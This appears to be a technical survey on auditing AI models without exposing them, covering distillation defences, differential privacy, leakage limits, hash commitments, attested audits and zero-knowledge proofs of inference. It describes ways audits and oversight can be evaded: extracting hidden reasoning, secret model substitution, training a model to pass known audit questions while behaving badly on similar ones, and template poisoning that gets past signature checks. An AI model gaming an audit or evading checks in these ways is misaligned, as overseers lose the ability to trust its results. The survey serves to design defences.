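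OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. In November the company set out its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) relays the main result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. O’Shei objects that users need the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. Evaluators need it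 for the same reason.

A benchmark of 1,000 questions is less than 1% of the size of the smallest campaign that Anthropic described, so one audit adds little to what a determined copier can already get from the public API. But the number of questions is only part of the risk. Libon and colleagues measure a copier's access by its query budget, its data budget (the number of different prompts available), and its interface profile (what the API accepts and returns).

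An audit agreement could set the number of queries, how much of the model's reasoning the evaluator sees, and whether safeguards are on. The owner could reasonably worry more about a few answers given with full reasoning and no safeguards than about a large number of plain answers.

Some defences against copying a model would ruin an audit because they change the model's answers. Libon and colleagues examined antidistillation sampling, which nudges the teacher, the model being copied, towards words that are likely to harm a student model trained on them. At the settings they considered usable, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. A copier could restore much of the student's accuracy by deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers.

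For an evaluator, a secretly altered answer is worse than a refusal, because it gives a false test result without warning. The US agencies nevertheless advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. Anthropic looks for high volume, repetitive prompts and a focus on a few valuable skills, and a benchmark run can have all three. *Caliber* warns that extraction traffic overlaps with legitimate heavy use and that detectors cannot reliably separate the two. An evaluator who works through an ordinary account could therefore measure the defence instead of the model, and should get the owner's assurance that such defences are off.

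### Training data and differential privacy

Models memorise some of their training text. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200, mainly by asking it to repeat one word forever. So an evaluator who receives a model's free-text answers may also receive someone's private data without wanting it.

Statistics can leak private data as well. Suppose the owner lets an evaluator count entries in a log of users but not see them. If the evaluator finds that 37 users asked about a certain disease, but only 36 when Ann is left out, then Ann asked about it. The owner could change each count slightly, but in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small changes don't protect the data if the evaluator can get enough counts.

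The database holds one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each of *n* people. An attacker can choose any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, and every answer is within *E* of the truth. The attacker then searches for a candidate database whose counts are all within *E* of the answers. Take the people who have a 1 in the candidate and a 0 in reality. The candidate's count for that group is the size of the group, and the true count is zero. Both are within *E* of the same answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same holds for people with a 0 in the candidate and a 1 in reality, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4*E* people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of them right.

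Asking about every group would take 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that asking about roughly *n*(log *n*)<sup>2</sup> randomly chosen groups is enough to reveal the database if the errors in the answers stay well below √*n*.

Differential privacy, which Trask and colleagues name as the chief technical tool for output privacy, makes it possible to calculate how much is too much. Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let *M* be a procedure that computes a result with some randomness in it. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

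Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε is 0.1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.11, so adding or removing Ann's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. The δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. To protect a count with δ = 0, the owner can add noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, so when ε is 0.1 it moves the count by 10 on average.

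Privacy losses add up. Under the basic composition rule, *k* results with parameters (ε<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>1</sub>) to (ε<sub>*k*</sub>, δ<sub>*k*</sub>) are together (Σε<sub>*i*</sub>, Σδ<sub>*i*</sub>)-private. A hundred questions at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10, and e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Keeping the total at 1 restricts each question to ε = 0.01 and raises the noise in each count to about 100. The total grows more slowly under sharper rules, but it always grows, so an owner has to fix a budget in advance.

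The method suits two tasks in an AI audit. One is protecting training records. The owner can add noise during training so that the weights hardly depend on any single record, and the same guarantee then covers every answer the model gives. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, and it does not hide a fact that appears in many records. The other task is protecting the evaluator's test questions from an owner who sees the result. On a test of 1,000 questions, changing one question changes the number of correct answers by at most one. At ε = 1, the noise shifts that number by an average of one, or 0.1 percentage points. A model that gets 70% right already has a standard error of 1.4 points from the choice of questions, so the noise adds almost no uncertainty to the score.

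Differential privacy cannot protect the model as a whole. A model's width does not depend on any one training record, so adding noise during training does not make it harder to measure. The same is true of the general skills a copier wants. The owner might try treating the entire model as the single record to protect, but then the guarantee would limit how much the audit's results could differ between any two models, including a safe one and a dangerous one. If an audit at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 fails a safe model 10% of the time, it could fail a dangerous model at most about 11% of the time. That difference is too small for the audit to do its job of telling safe models from dangerous ones.

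### How much fits into 1,000 answers

The number of answers limits how much an audit can reveal about the model as a whole. A thousand yes/no answers can form at most 2<sup>1,000</sup> different sequences, so they carry at most 1,000 bits. A model with 400 billion weights of 4 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. Even if the evaluator chose every question perfectly, the answers would carry less than a billionth as many bits as the weights.

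*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against theft built on this reasoning, called egress limiting. If a data centre holding the 200 gigabytes of weights in the example above lets out only 10 gigabytes in total, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use.

The limit on how much an audit's answers can reveal about the model depends heavily on their form. Rinberg and colleagues allow about 17 bits for each token of text, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens could carry up to 8.5 million bits. If the answers instead include a score for every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, at 16 bits per score, they could carry up to 1.6 million bits for each token the model writes. Both figures are upper bounds, and real text carries much less because most of it is predictable.

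Bit counts also don't measure the value of what leaks. With eight bits, or eight yes-or-no answers, an evaluator allowed to ask about the design could find the layer count of any model with up to 256 layers by halving the range each time, starting with "more than 128 layers?". A single bit can reveal that a model has an unpatched weakness. A cap on bits therefore prevents copying the weights but does little to protect small, valuable facts.

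Skills lie somewhere in between. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt problems in mathematics, science and coding, then ask a stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about its attempt. Haiku used the answers to revise its solution. With these ten bits of information, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and it had failed on the easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

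Most of that gain did not come from Opus. The researchers ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, and it did nearly as well:

| Benchmark | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers | Opus writes and answers the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
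| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Haiku often needed only to check its own work. In 31% of the rescued problems, Opus had answered "yes" to every question. The larger gains in the last column came when Opus also wrote the questions, but those questions would also carry information out of a protected machine, bringing the total above ten bits. Opus could also see the correct solution while it answered.

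The experiment therefore gives little reason to fear that a few yes/no answers will transfer a general skill. Haiku got help with one problem at a time and did no better on the next. But the answers can still help an asker who knows which question to ask, and an expert evaluator would ask better questions than Haiku.

### Limits on answers and what they cost

An owner can restrict the results in several ways, each of which takes something from the evaluator.

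| Limit | What it protects | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | A result out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits; rounded to the nearest 10%, it carries 3.5 | Small differences between versions of a model |
| Noise | Single records, if the noise is large enough | Precision, or the time to run a larger test |
| Pass or fail | Everything except one bit | The difference between a near miss and a complete failure, and any view of gradual change |
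| Query budget | The total amount of information released | Accuracy: with 100 questions in place of 1,000, the standard error at a score of 50% rises from 1.6 to 5 points |
| Delay | Secrets that lose value with age | Timeliness, since the owner may have replaced the model by then |
| Human review | Secrets that a person can recognise, such as a quoted user record | Speed, and independence if the reviewer works for the owner |

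Rounding, noise and pass/fail results offer little protection without a query budget. An evaluator who can move the pass mark and repeat the test can find an exact score out of 1,000 in ten attempts, by halving the range each time. Carlini and colleagues used much the same method to recover scores from an API that showed none. Repeating a query also weakens noise. If each repeat gets fresh noise, the average of 100 repeats has a tenth of the error of a single answer. The system can prevent this by returning the same noisy answer every time, or by counting each repeat against the budget.

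Query budgets are hard to enforce on a public API because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the provider would have to track every user's queries and catch people who spread them over several accounts. A budget chosen to stop people measuring a model's width could also reveal that width if its size depended on it. An audit avoids most of these problems because the owner knows who the evaluator is and can count every question. It is still hard to decide what the budget is for, because an evaluator who must save questions will follow up fewer surprises.

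Human review brings back the problem of recursive oversight, because somebody has to read the answers before anyone else is allowed to. It also misses information that a reader can't see, such as a model's width in a table of probabilities.

For a fixed benchmark, it is usually best to grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the total score. For 1,000 questions, this reveals about ten bits, regardless of the answers' length, and the evaluator still gets the exact score. However, the evaluator cannot read the answers, and so cannot notice if the grading program misjudged them or the model behaved oddly in a way the test was not designed to catch.

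### Leaks through proofs and refusals

A result may come with a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it. The proof is also an output, and it can be far larger than the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, or more than a billion bits, even if the answer is a single "yes".

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates how quickly they would give away secret weights. The system arranges the weights in columns, and a typical large column holds 2<sup>23</sup> values. It encodes each such column as 2<sup>24</sup> symbols, in such a way that any half of the symbols determine the rest. The symbols sit in 2<sup>22</sup> groups of four. Each proof opens 153 groups at random so that the verifier can check them. After *T* proofs, a person who has kept them all holds an expected fraction of

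1 − e<sup>−153*T*/2<sup>22</sup></sup>

of the groups. This reaches one half when *T* = 2<sup>22</sup> × ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000. From then on, ordinary linear algebra recovers every weight. At one proof per question, an evaluator would get there after 19 runs of a 1,000-question benchmark. Solberg accordingly recommends the present system only for models whose weights are already public. An owner with secret weights needs proofs that are zero-knowledge.

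The zero-knowledge guarantee covers the proofs an owner produces, but not its failures to produce one. Many proof systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that is easier to prove. The two versions occasionally disagree, and an honest owner then cannot prove the answer it gave. Song points out that these failures depend on the model's hidden internal values, so each failure reveals something about them. For example, an evaluator might want to know which of two models is running, when one fails on a certain prompt about once in 2<sup>20</sup> attempts (roughly a million) and the other never does. If the first model is running, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 2<sup>20</sup> attempts, and a single failure identifies it.

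Song's remedy is to set tolerances so that ordinary rounding can never cause a failure, and to let proofs fail only for reasons anyone can check, such as an outage announced to all customers. The size of a proof and the time it takes to arrive must not depend on the secrets either.

The same reasoning applies when a person refuses to release a result. If an owner looks at each result and withholds only those that expose a weakness, an evaluator who knows this can infer a weakness from every refusal. The owner can avoid revealing this by deciding whether to allow a question before seeing the answer, on grounds that would be the same for any model.

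## Proving that the right model and the right test were used

Limits on an audit's answers protect the owner's secrets, but they don't ensure that the evaluator tests the right model. Because of the edit problem, an owner could submit a cautious version for audit and sell a different one. It could also sell the audited model but send some customers' questions to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that answers a random share of requests with a cheaper model. This substitution is hardest to detect when the share is small, and it still saves money. After seeing the results, the evaluator could also cheat by dropping the questions that a favoured company's model got wrong or by moving the pass mark.

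Outsiders can look for a switched model by comparing answers. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a model's log-probabilities reveal even a minor update, but only to an auditor who has a copy of the genuine model. *API-TAIL* uses the text of the answers instead of log-probabilities, but it also needs a copy of the weights, which nobody outside has if the model is secret. Detecting a switch without a copy is harder because related models can behave very similarly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that a provider can obscure the remaining differences by editing prompts or answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, and that users need a way to check hashes of the weights and the software that runs them.

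### Hashes and commitments

Hashes can identify a model or a test in the same way they identify software in an attestation. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that make hashes useful for security: finding two files with the same hash is infeasible (collision resistance), and so is working back from a hash to a file that produces it (preimage resistance).

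A plain hash can still give away a secret that is easy to guess. If an outsider suspects what an owner's private instructions say, the outsider can hash the guess and compare. To prevent this, the owner mixes in a long random number *r*, called a nonce, and publishes

*C* = SHA-256(*m*, *r*),

where *m* is the hidden object, such as a model or a test. To open the commitment, the owner reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *C*. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that *C* reveals nothing about *m*, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot open *C* to a different object. In this construction, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies to model weights, the nonce does the hiding and collision resistance does the binding.

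Both sides must first agree on how to write the model to a file, since the same weights saved in a different order give a different hash. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took Gan and Ghodsi up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. They made hashing up to 269 times faster by moving it to a GPU, so it is practical to check a model every time it is loaded.

### A Merkle tree with four questions

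With a simple commitment, an evaluator has to reveal every question to prove that one was in the test. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each question separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains.

In a toy example, a test has four questions, written as the numbers 12, 45, 31 and 80, and the hash *h*(*a*, *b*) is the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*. As in *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking AI training, the evaluator hashes each question together with its position, counting from 0, so that nobody can reorder the questions later.

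| Part of the tree | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question 0 | *h*(0, 12) | 84 |
| Question 1 | *h*(1, 45) | 18 |
| Question 2 | *h*(2, 31) | 23 |
| Question 3 | *h*(3, 80) | 69 |
| Left pair | *h*(84, 18) | 78 |
| Right pair | *h*(23, 69) | 52 |
| Root | *h*(78, 52) | 98 |

The evaluator publishes 98 before the test. To prove later that question 2 was 31, it reveals 31 and the hashes 69 and 78. A checker computes *h*(2, 31) = 23, then *h*(23, 69) = 52, then *h*(78, 52) = 98, which matches the published value. If the evaluator had changed the question to 32, the checker would have got 45.

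A test of 1,000 questions needs only ten such hashes per proof, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. The toy hash would be unsafe in practice because it has only 100 possible values, so anyone could find another question that leads to 98. A real tree would also give each question its own nonce. Otherwise the checker, who now knows the hash of question 3, could use it to test guesses about that question.

### Signatures and audit registries

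A root does not show who published it, so the publisher adds a digital signature, a value computed from the root with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but no one can forge one without the private key. An auditor can also sign the owner's commitment, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Customers can then see which auditor approved which model.

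Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted registry where people can look up models, audits and findings. The registry's operator must not be able to rewrite it, so *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends an append-only log built on a Merkle tree. Whenever the operator adds entries, it publishes a new root and a short proof that the new tree still contains the old one. It cannot produce that proof if it has deleted or altered an entry. The method depends on people keeping old roots and comparing them, since a dishonest operator could show one log to the auditor and another to customers.

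Bicakci's design is for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules and software. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the list, and would prefer an independent custodian. The same conflict would arise if an AI company kept the register of its own audits.

### From the audit to a customer's answer

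*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete chain from an audit to a customer:

1. A secure enclave takes in the owner's model and the evaluator's test. It hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
2. The enclave publishes an attestation in a public log, tying the result to the three hashes.
3. To serve customers, the owner loads the model into another enclave. This enclave compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ.
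4. Each customer receives an answer with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. The customer's software checks the attestation against the log.

The customer can keep the attestation and show it to a regulator if the answer causes harm. An owner that does not serve customers from an enclave could instead supply zero-knowledge proofs that the committed model produced the answers. Without an attestation or a proof, the log shows only that the owner once had a model that passed the test.

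Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and three benchmarks. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the model on an unprotected GPU. To fit the model into the enclave, they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version on the GPU scored 58.9%. Part of this gap arose because the two setups could handle different amounts of text at once.

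Their design also lets an owner audit a compressed model and sell the full one, with an attestation that the owner made the compressed model from the full one. The attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike. Given a gap of 7.5 points, an evaluator should test the version on sale whenever the hardware allows it.

### What to commit besides the weights

How an owner runs a model affects its behavior, so an owner who commits only to the weights can still change much of the product.

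| Item | What the owner could change after the audit |
|---|---|
| System prompt (private instructions placed before the user's text) | Remove an instruction to refuse dangerous requests |
| Number format | Compress the weights to save money, which can lower accuracy |
| Safety filters | Switch off the separate programs that block harmful prompts or answers |
| Tools | Give the model web search or the ability to run code |
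| Sampling settings | Make the choice of each word more random, so that rare answers become more common |
| Serving software | Alter the code and templates that prepare each prompt |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates and the surrounding code. The attack gets past a signature check if the publisher signed only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers of open models rarely do this because they expect users to edit the templates.

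An owner could make each item a branch of one Merkle tree and publish the root. It could then reveal the number format to customers while keeping the system prompt secret. The registry may also need to list several approved setups, because an honest provider may run the same model in more than one way, as *API-TAIL* points out. A certificate for every answer could show which setup a customer got. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes one that includes the hash of the weights, the number format and the software version.

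### Fixing the test before the run

The evaluator's tree should contain the questions, the grading rules and code, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed. If the evaluator publishes the root before the run, it cannot drop a question unnoticed afterwards. It can reveal a few questions to a critic who doubts the result, and all of them once it retires the test. An evaluator could still run five tests and report only one. A registry could prevent this by requiring an entry before every run, so anyone could see which results were missing.

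The owner has to commit to its model before seeing any of the audit questions. Since a commitment doesn't reveal its contents, the owner and the evaluator can exchange commitments first and load the real files afterwards. Luck and colleagues show that an owner who knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass the audit and behave badly on similar questions. The commitment and the proof that the model passed would both still be valid. They conclude that audits need fresh questions, and that public benchmarks and tests the owner has largely learned from earlier audits are unsuitable.

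### Updates and fine-tuning

Any update breaks the link between a model and its audit, because the hash changes completely whether the owner corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt or retrains the model to design weapons. A Merkle tree shows which parts changed. Gan and Ghodsi's system can store a separate hash for each layer of a model, which would show that fine-tuning altered only some of them. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so the number of altered layers is a poor guide to risk.

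*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link a fine-tuned model to its original. The company publishes a hash of the original model, and the customer supplies the training data and settings. During training, the company gives the customer hashes of the model's intermediate states. The customer later picks parts of the training at random, and an enclave recomputes them. Sixty random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one faked part if the company faked 5% of them, but only a 6% chance if it faked one in 1,000. Even if every check passed, that would show only that the company followed the agreed procedure, which may itself have weakened the model's safeguards.

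A re-audit rule could depend on which branch of the tree had changed. After a new system prompt or filter, an enclave could automatically rerun the old test if the owner had never seen the questions. New weights or tools could require a full audit with fresh questions. An urgent security fix could be deployed immediately, with a provisional entry in the registry and a deadline for testing. A strict rule would delay useful repairs, but a loose one would let an owner change the model substantially through a series of small exempt changes. The rule should therefore measure each change from the last audited version, and audits should expire after a set time.

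### What a commitment does not show

An owner can commit to a dangerous model as easily as to a safe one. Bicakci similarly points out that if scoring rules are flawed, a valid record proves only that the agency applied them consistently. The commitment may also be incomplete, for example if the owner leaves a tool off the list. It also does not show that the owner has no other models, which matters most in agreements between rivals.

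A record of where training data came from is not a proof, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that companies publish commitments to their training data, which a regulator could later ask them to open. This would catch a company that altered its records after a complaint, but not one that had left pirated books out of them from the start.

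That survey goes further, arguing that the randomness in most training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to check a model's weights against its data and training method. That claim seems too strong when the trainer saves intermediate states, since Jin and colleagues check fine-tuning by recomputing short stretches of it and allowing for small rounding differences. But even proof that a company trained on certain documents would not show where it got them. The regulator would need a signature from each supplier to establish that, and most text on the web is unsigned.

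### Tang's proposal for replayable safety tests

In July 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish all the code of the social network X. According to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026), outside reviewers would check that the published code matched the code on X's servers. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays a report that X released much of the code in August, including the system that ranks posts in its "For You" feed. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, had invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with that release. Tang (2026) wrote in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that publishing the weights alone could help fraudsters and would not show which system had been released.

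Tang proposes three steps for companies that release AI models:

1. The company includes a hash in the name of each version, and makes it possible to run the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs the safety tests for its system card, the report published with a new model, inside a secure enclave that records complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will be made public. This could be when public models already surpass it on every risk the company tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the tests.

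Exact replay takes some care because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. Tang suggests that, before the model is public, zero-knowledge proofs could show that it produced particular outputs.

Tang compares this with reproducible software builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program, and with a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Tang describes both as the norm for proprietary operating systems, whereas a company could change "Model 4.5" overnight without changing its name. The gap is real, but the comparison overstates what these practices offer, since outsiders cannot rebuild a program without its source code. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) also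 points out that a bill of materials does not prove how a program reached the user. Since nobody can reliably retrain a large model and get identical weights, Tang's plan has people replay the tests instead of rebuilding the model.

The plan leaves a company some room to cheat. It could keep the hash in a model's name while serving a different model, unless each answer came with an attestation or a proof. It could also run the tests in private and start recording only once the model passed. Escrow would discourage switching models, because customers who had kept their prompts, settings and answers could rerun the prompts with the same settings on the released copy and compare the answers. But they might have to wait years for the release, and would have relied on the model in the meantime.

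## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an answer

A customer who relies on an attestation must trust the chip's maker. A proof of inference relies on cryptography instead. The model's owner, acting as prover, attaches a proof to an answer, and the evaluator or customer, acting as verifier, checks it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. For years this was practical only for small models, because generating the proof took many orders of magnitude longer than generating the answer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can handle a model with 400 billion weights, but only on short texts.

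### The claim and its guarantees

Let *f* be the model's architecture, including its rule for choosing each token. Both sides know *f*. The owner holds the secret weights *W* and has published a commitment *C* to them, using a random number *r* to hide them. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the owner claims:

there exist *W* and *r* such that Commit(*W*, *r*) = *C* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

A zero-knowledge proof of this claim has three properties:

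- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a negligible chance.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, someone who knows only *f*, *C*, *x* and *y* could write a fake proof that nobody can tell from a real one, provided they may choose the verifier's random challenges in advance. A real prover cannot do that. Since the fake contains no secrets, neither does the real proof.

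The claim as written does not guarantee that the owner's committed model produced *y*. A commitment is far shorter than a model, so a vast number of different files must share the same *C*, and one of them might well produce *y*. Proof systems therefore aim for a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who convinces the verifier must hold weights that match *C* and produce *y*. Because nobody can find two files with the same *C*, those weights must be the ones the owner committed to.

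### Turning the model into equations

Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding makes exact replay difficult. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial APIs give varying answers even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token. A proof needs a single right answer, so the first step is to build an integer copy of the model.

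Suppose two weights are 0.37 and −0.81, and their inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. The exact result is 0.37 × 1.5 − 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.15. To make the copy, the owner multiplies every number by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The copy then computes 6 × 24 − 13 × 8 = 40, and dividing by 16 × 16 gives about 0.156. Rounding introduces this small error, but whole-number arithmetic gives the same result every time.

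Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, where totals wrap round at a large prime. A cheating prover could therefore claim a false total that differs from the true one by exactly the prime, and it would satisfy the same equation. Solberg uses a prime of about 2<sup>31</sup> in Sable, and a sum of 2<sup>15</sup> products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2<sup>29</sup>. Sable therefore has to prove that every quantity stays small enough not to wrap.

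Next, the prover runs the integer model and records every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Sable's record contains about 600 billion numbers. The prover commits to the record before it learns which checks it will face, so it cannot adjust the numbers to pass them. The claim about the answer is now a long list of simple equations between committed numbers.

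### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking such a product is much cheaper than computing it. Take the matrices below, with semicolons between the rows:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8].

The true product is [19 22; 43 50], but a prover claims that it is *D* = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say *v* = (3, 5), and multiplies it by both sides:

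- *B* × *v* = (5 × 3 + 6 × 5, 7 × 3 + 8 × 5) = (45, 61)
- *A* × (*B* × *v*) = (45 + 2 × 61, 3 × 45 + 4 × 61) = (167, 379)
- *D* × *v* = (19 × 3 + 22 × 5, 43 × 3 + 51 × 5) = (167, 384)

The second numbers differ, so the claim is false. The test would have missed this error only if the second number in *v* had been 0. If the verifier draws each number from 0 to 9, any wrong product has at most a one in ten chance of passing, and drawing from a larger range makes the chance negligible.

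Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, while the test takes 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. When *n* is 4,096, the usual method takes 69 billion multiplications and the test takes 50 million, nearly 1,400 times fewer.

Freivalds' verifier still has to read all the matrices, and one of them holds the secret weights. In the sum-check protocol, which most provers for large models use, the verifier needs only one number from each matrix. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. For example, a model multiplies the inputs 2 and 5 by the weights 3 and 4, and the prover claims that the total is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. A straight line can represent each pair. The line *a*(*t*) = 2 + 3*t* gives the inputs at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and *w*(*t*) = 3 + *t* gives the weights.

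1. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, *p*(*t*) = 6 + 11*t* + 3*t*<sup>2</sup>.
2. The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The verifier picks a random *t*, say 10, and computes *p*(10) = 416.
4. The prover shows that the committed numbers give *a*(10) = 32 and *w*(10) = 13, and the verifier checks that 32 × 13 = 416.

A prover who claimed a total of 27 would have to send a different formula. For example, 6 + 12*t* + 3*t*<sup>2</sup> passes the second step but gives 426 at *t* = 10. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two of the roughly 2<sup>64</sup> possible values of *t*, so the false claim would almost certainly fail.

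Each round of a sum-check halves the number of terms. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms takes *n* rounds, so 4,096 terms take 12. FlashProve runs about 2,000 sum-checks for each inference, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

The value *w*(10) = 13 combines the two secret weights, and enough such values would reveal the weights. A zero-knowledge system therefore has to add random masks to everything the verifier sees.

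### Lookup tables and challenges

Some steps in a model, such as exponentials and square roots, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the designers fix a table of all permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

One way to show this, which Sable uses, is to compare two sums of fractions. Suppose each pair has been turned into a single number, the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the model used 4 twice and 9 once. The prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks at a random *z* that

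1/(*z* − 4) + 1/(*z* − 4) + 1/(*z* − 9) = 0/(*z* − 1) + 2/(*z* − 4) + 1/(*z* − 9).

A forbidden value such as 5 would add 1/(*z* − 5) on the left, with nothing on the right to match it. But because the arithmetic wraps around at the field's prime, those fractions would add up to zero if the prover used the forbidden value as many times as that prime. Sable's longest run makes about 700 billion lookups with a prime of about 2 billion, so Solberg splits the lookups into batches smaller than the prime.

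In all these checks, the verifier sends its random challenges only after the prover has committed. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the prover instead derives each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. Changing any earlier number changes the challenges, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones. It can still retry in private until a false proof passes, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. For Sable, Solberg calculates a chance of 2<sup>−103</sup> at each round. Even with 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, the prover would have only about a one in 550 billion chance of succeeding.

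FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a short proof of this kind that also hides the secrets. Its security depends on a hash function that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to generate. Xia and colleagues give several reasons. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and until very recently provers didn't use the chips' fastest circuits. The record of the computation is also much larger than the model. The prover has to encode and hash the whole record, and often has to move it in and out of GPU memory because it doesn't fit.

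Xia and colleagues also collect speeds reported by earlier projects. zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 21.8 seconds on a CPU server to prove a pass of GPT-2, a far smaller model. A single pass yields only one new token, so proving a long answer this way means repeating much of the work for every token. DeepProve avoids this repetition by proving the whole generated text at once. It proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3.

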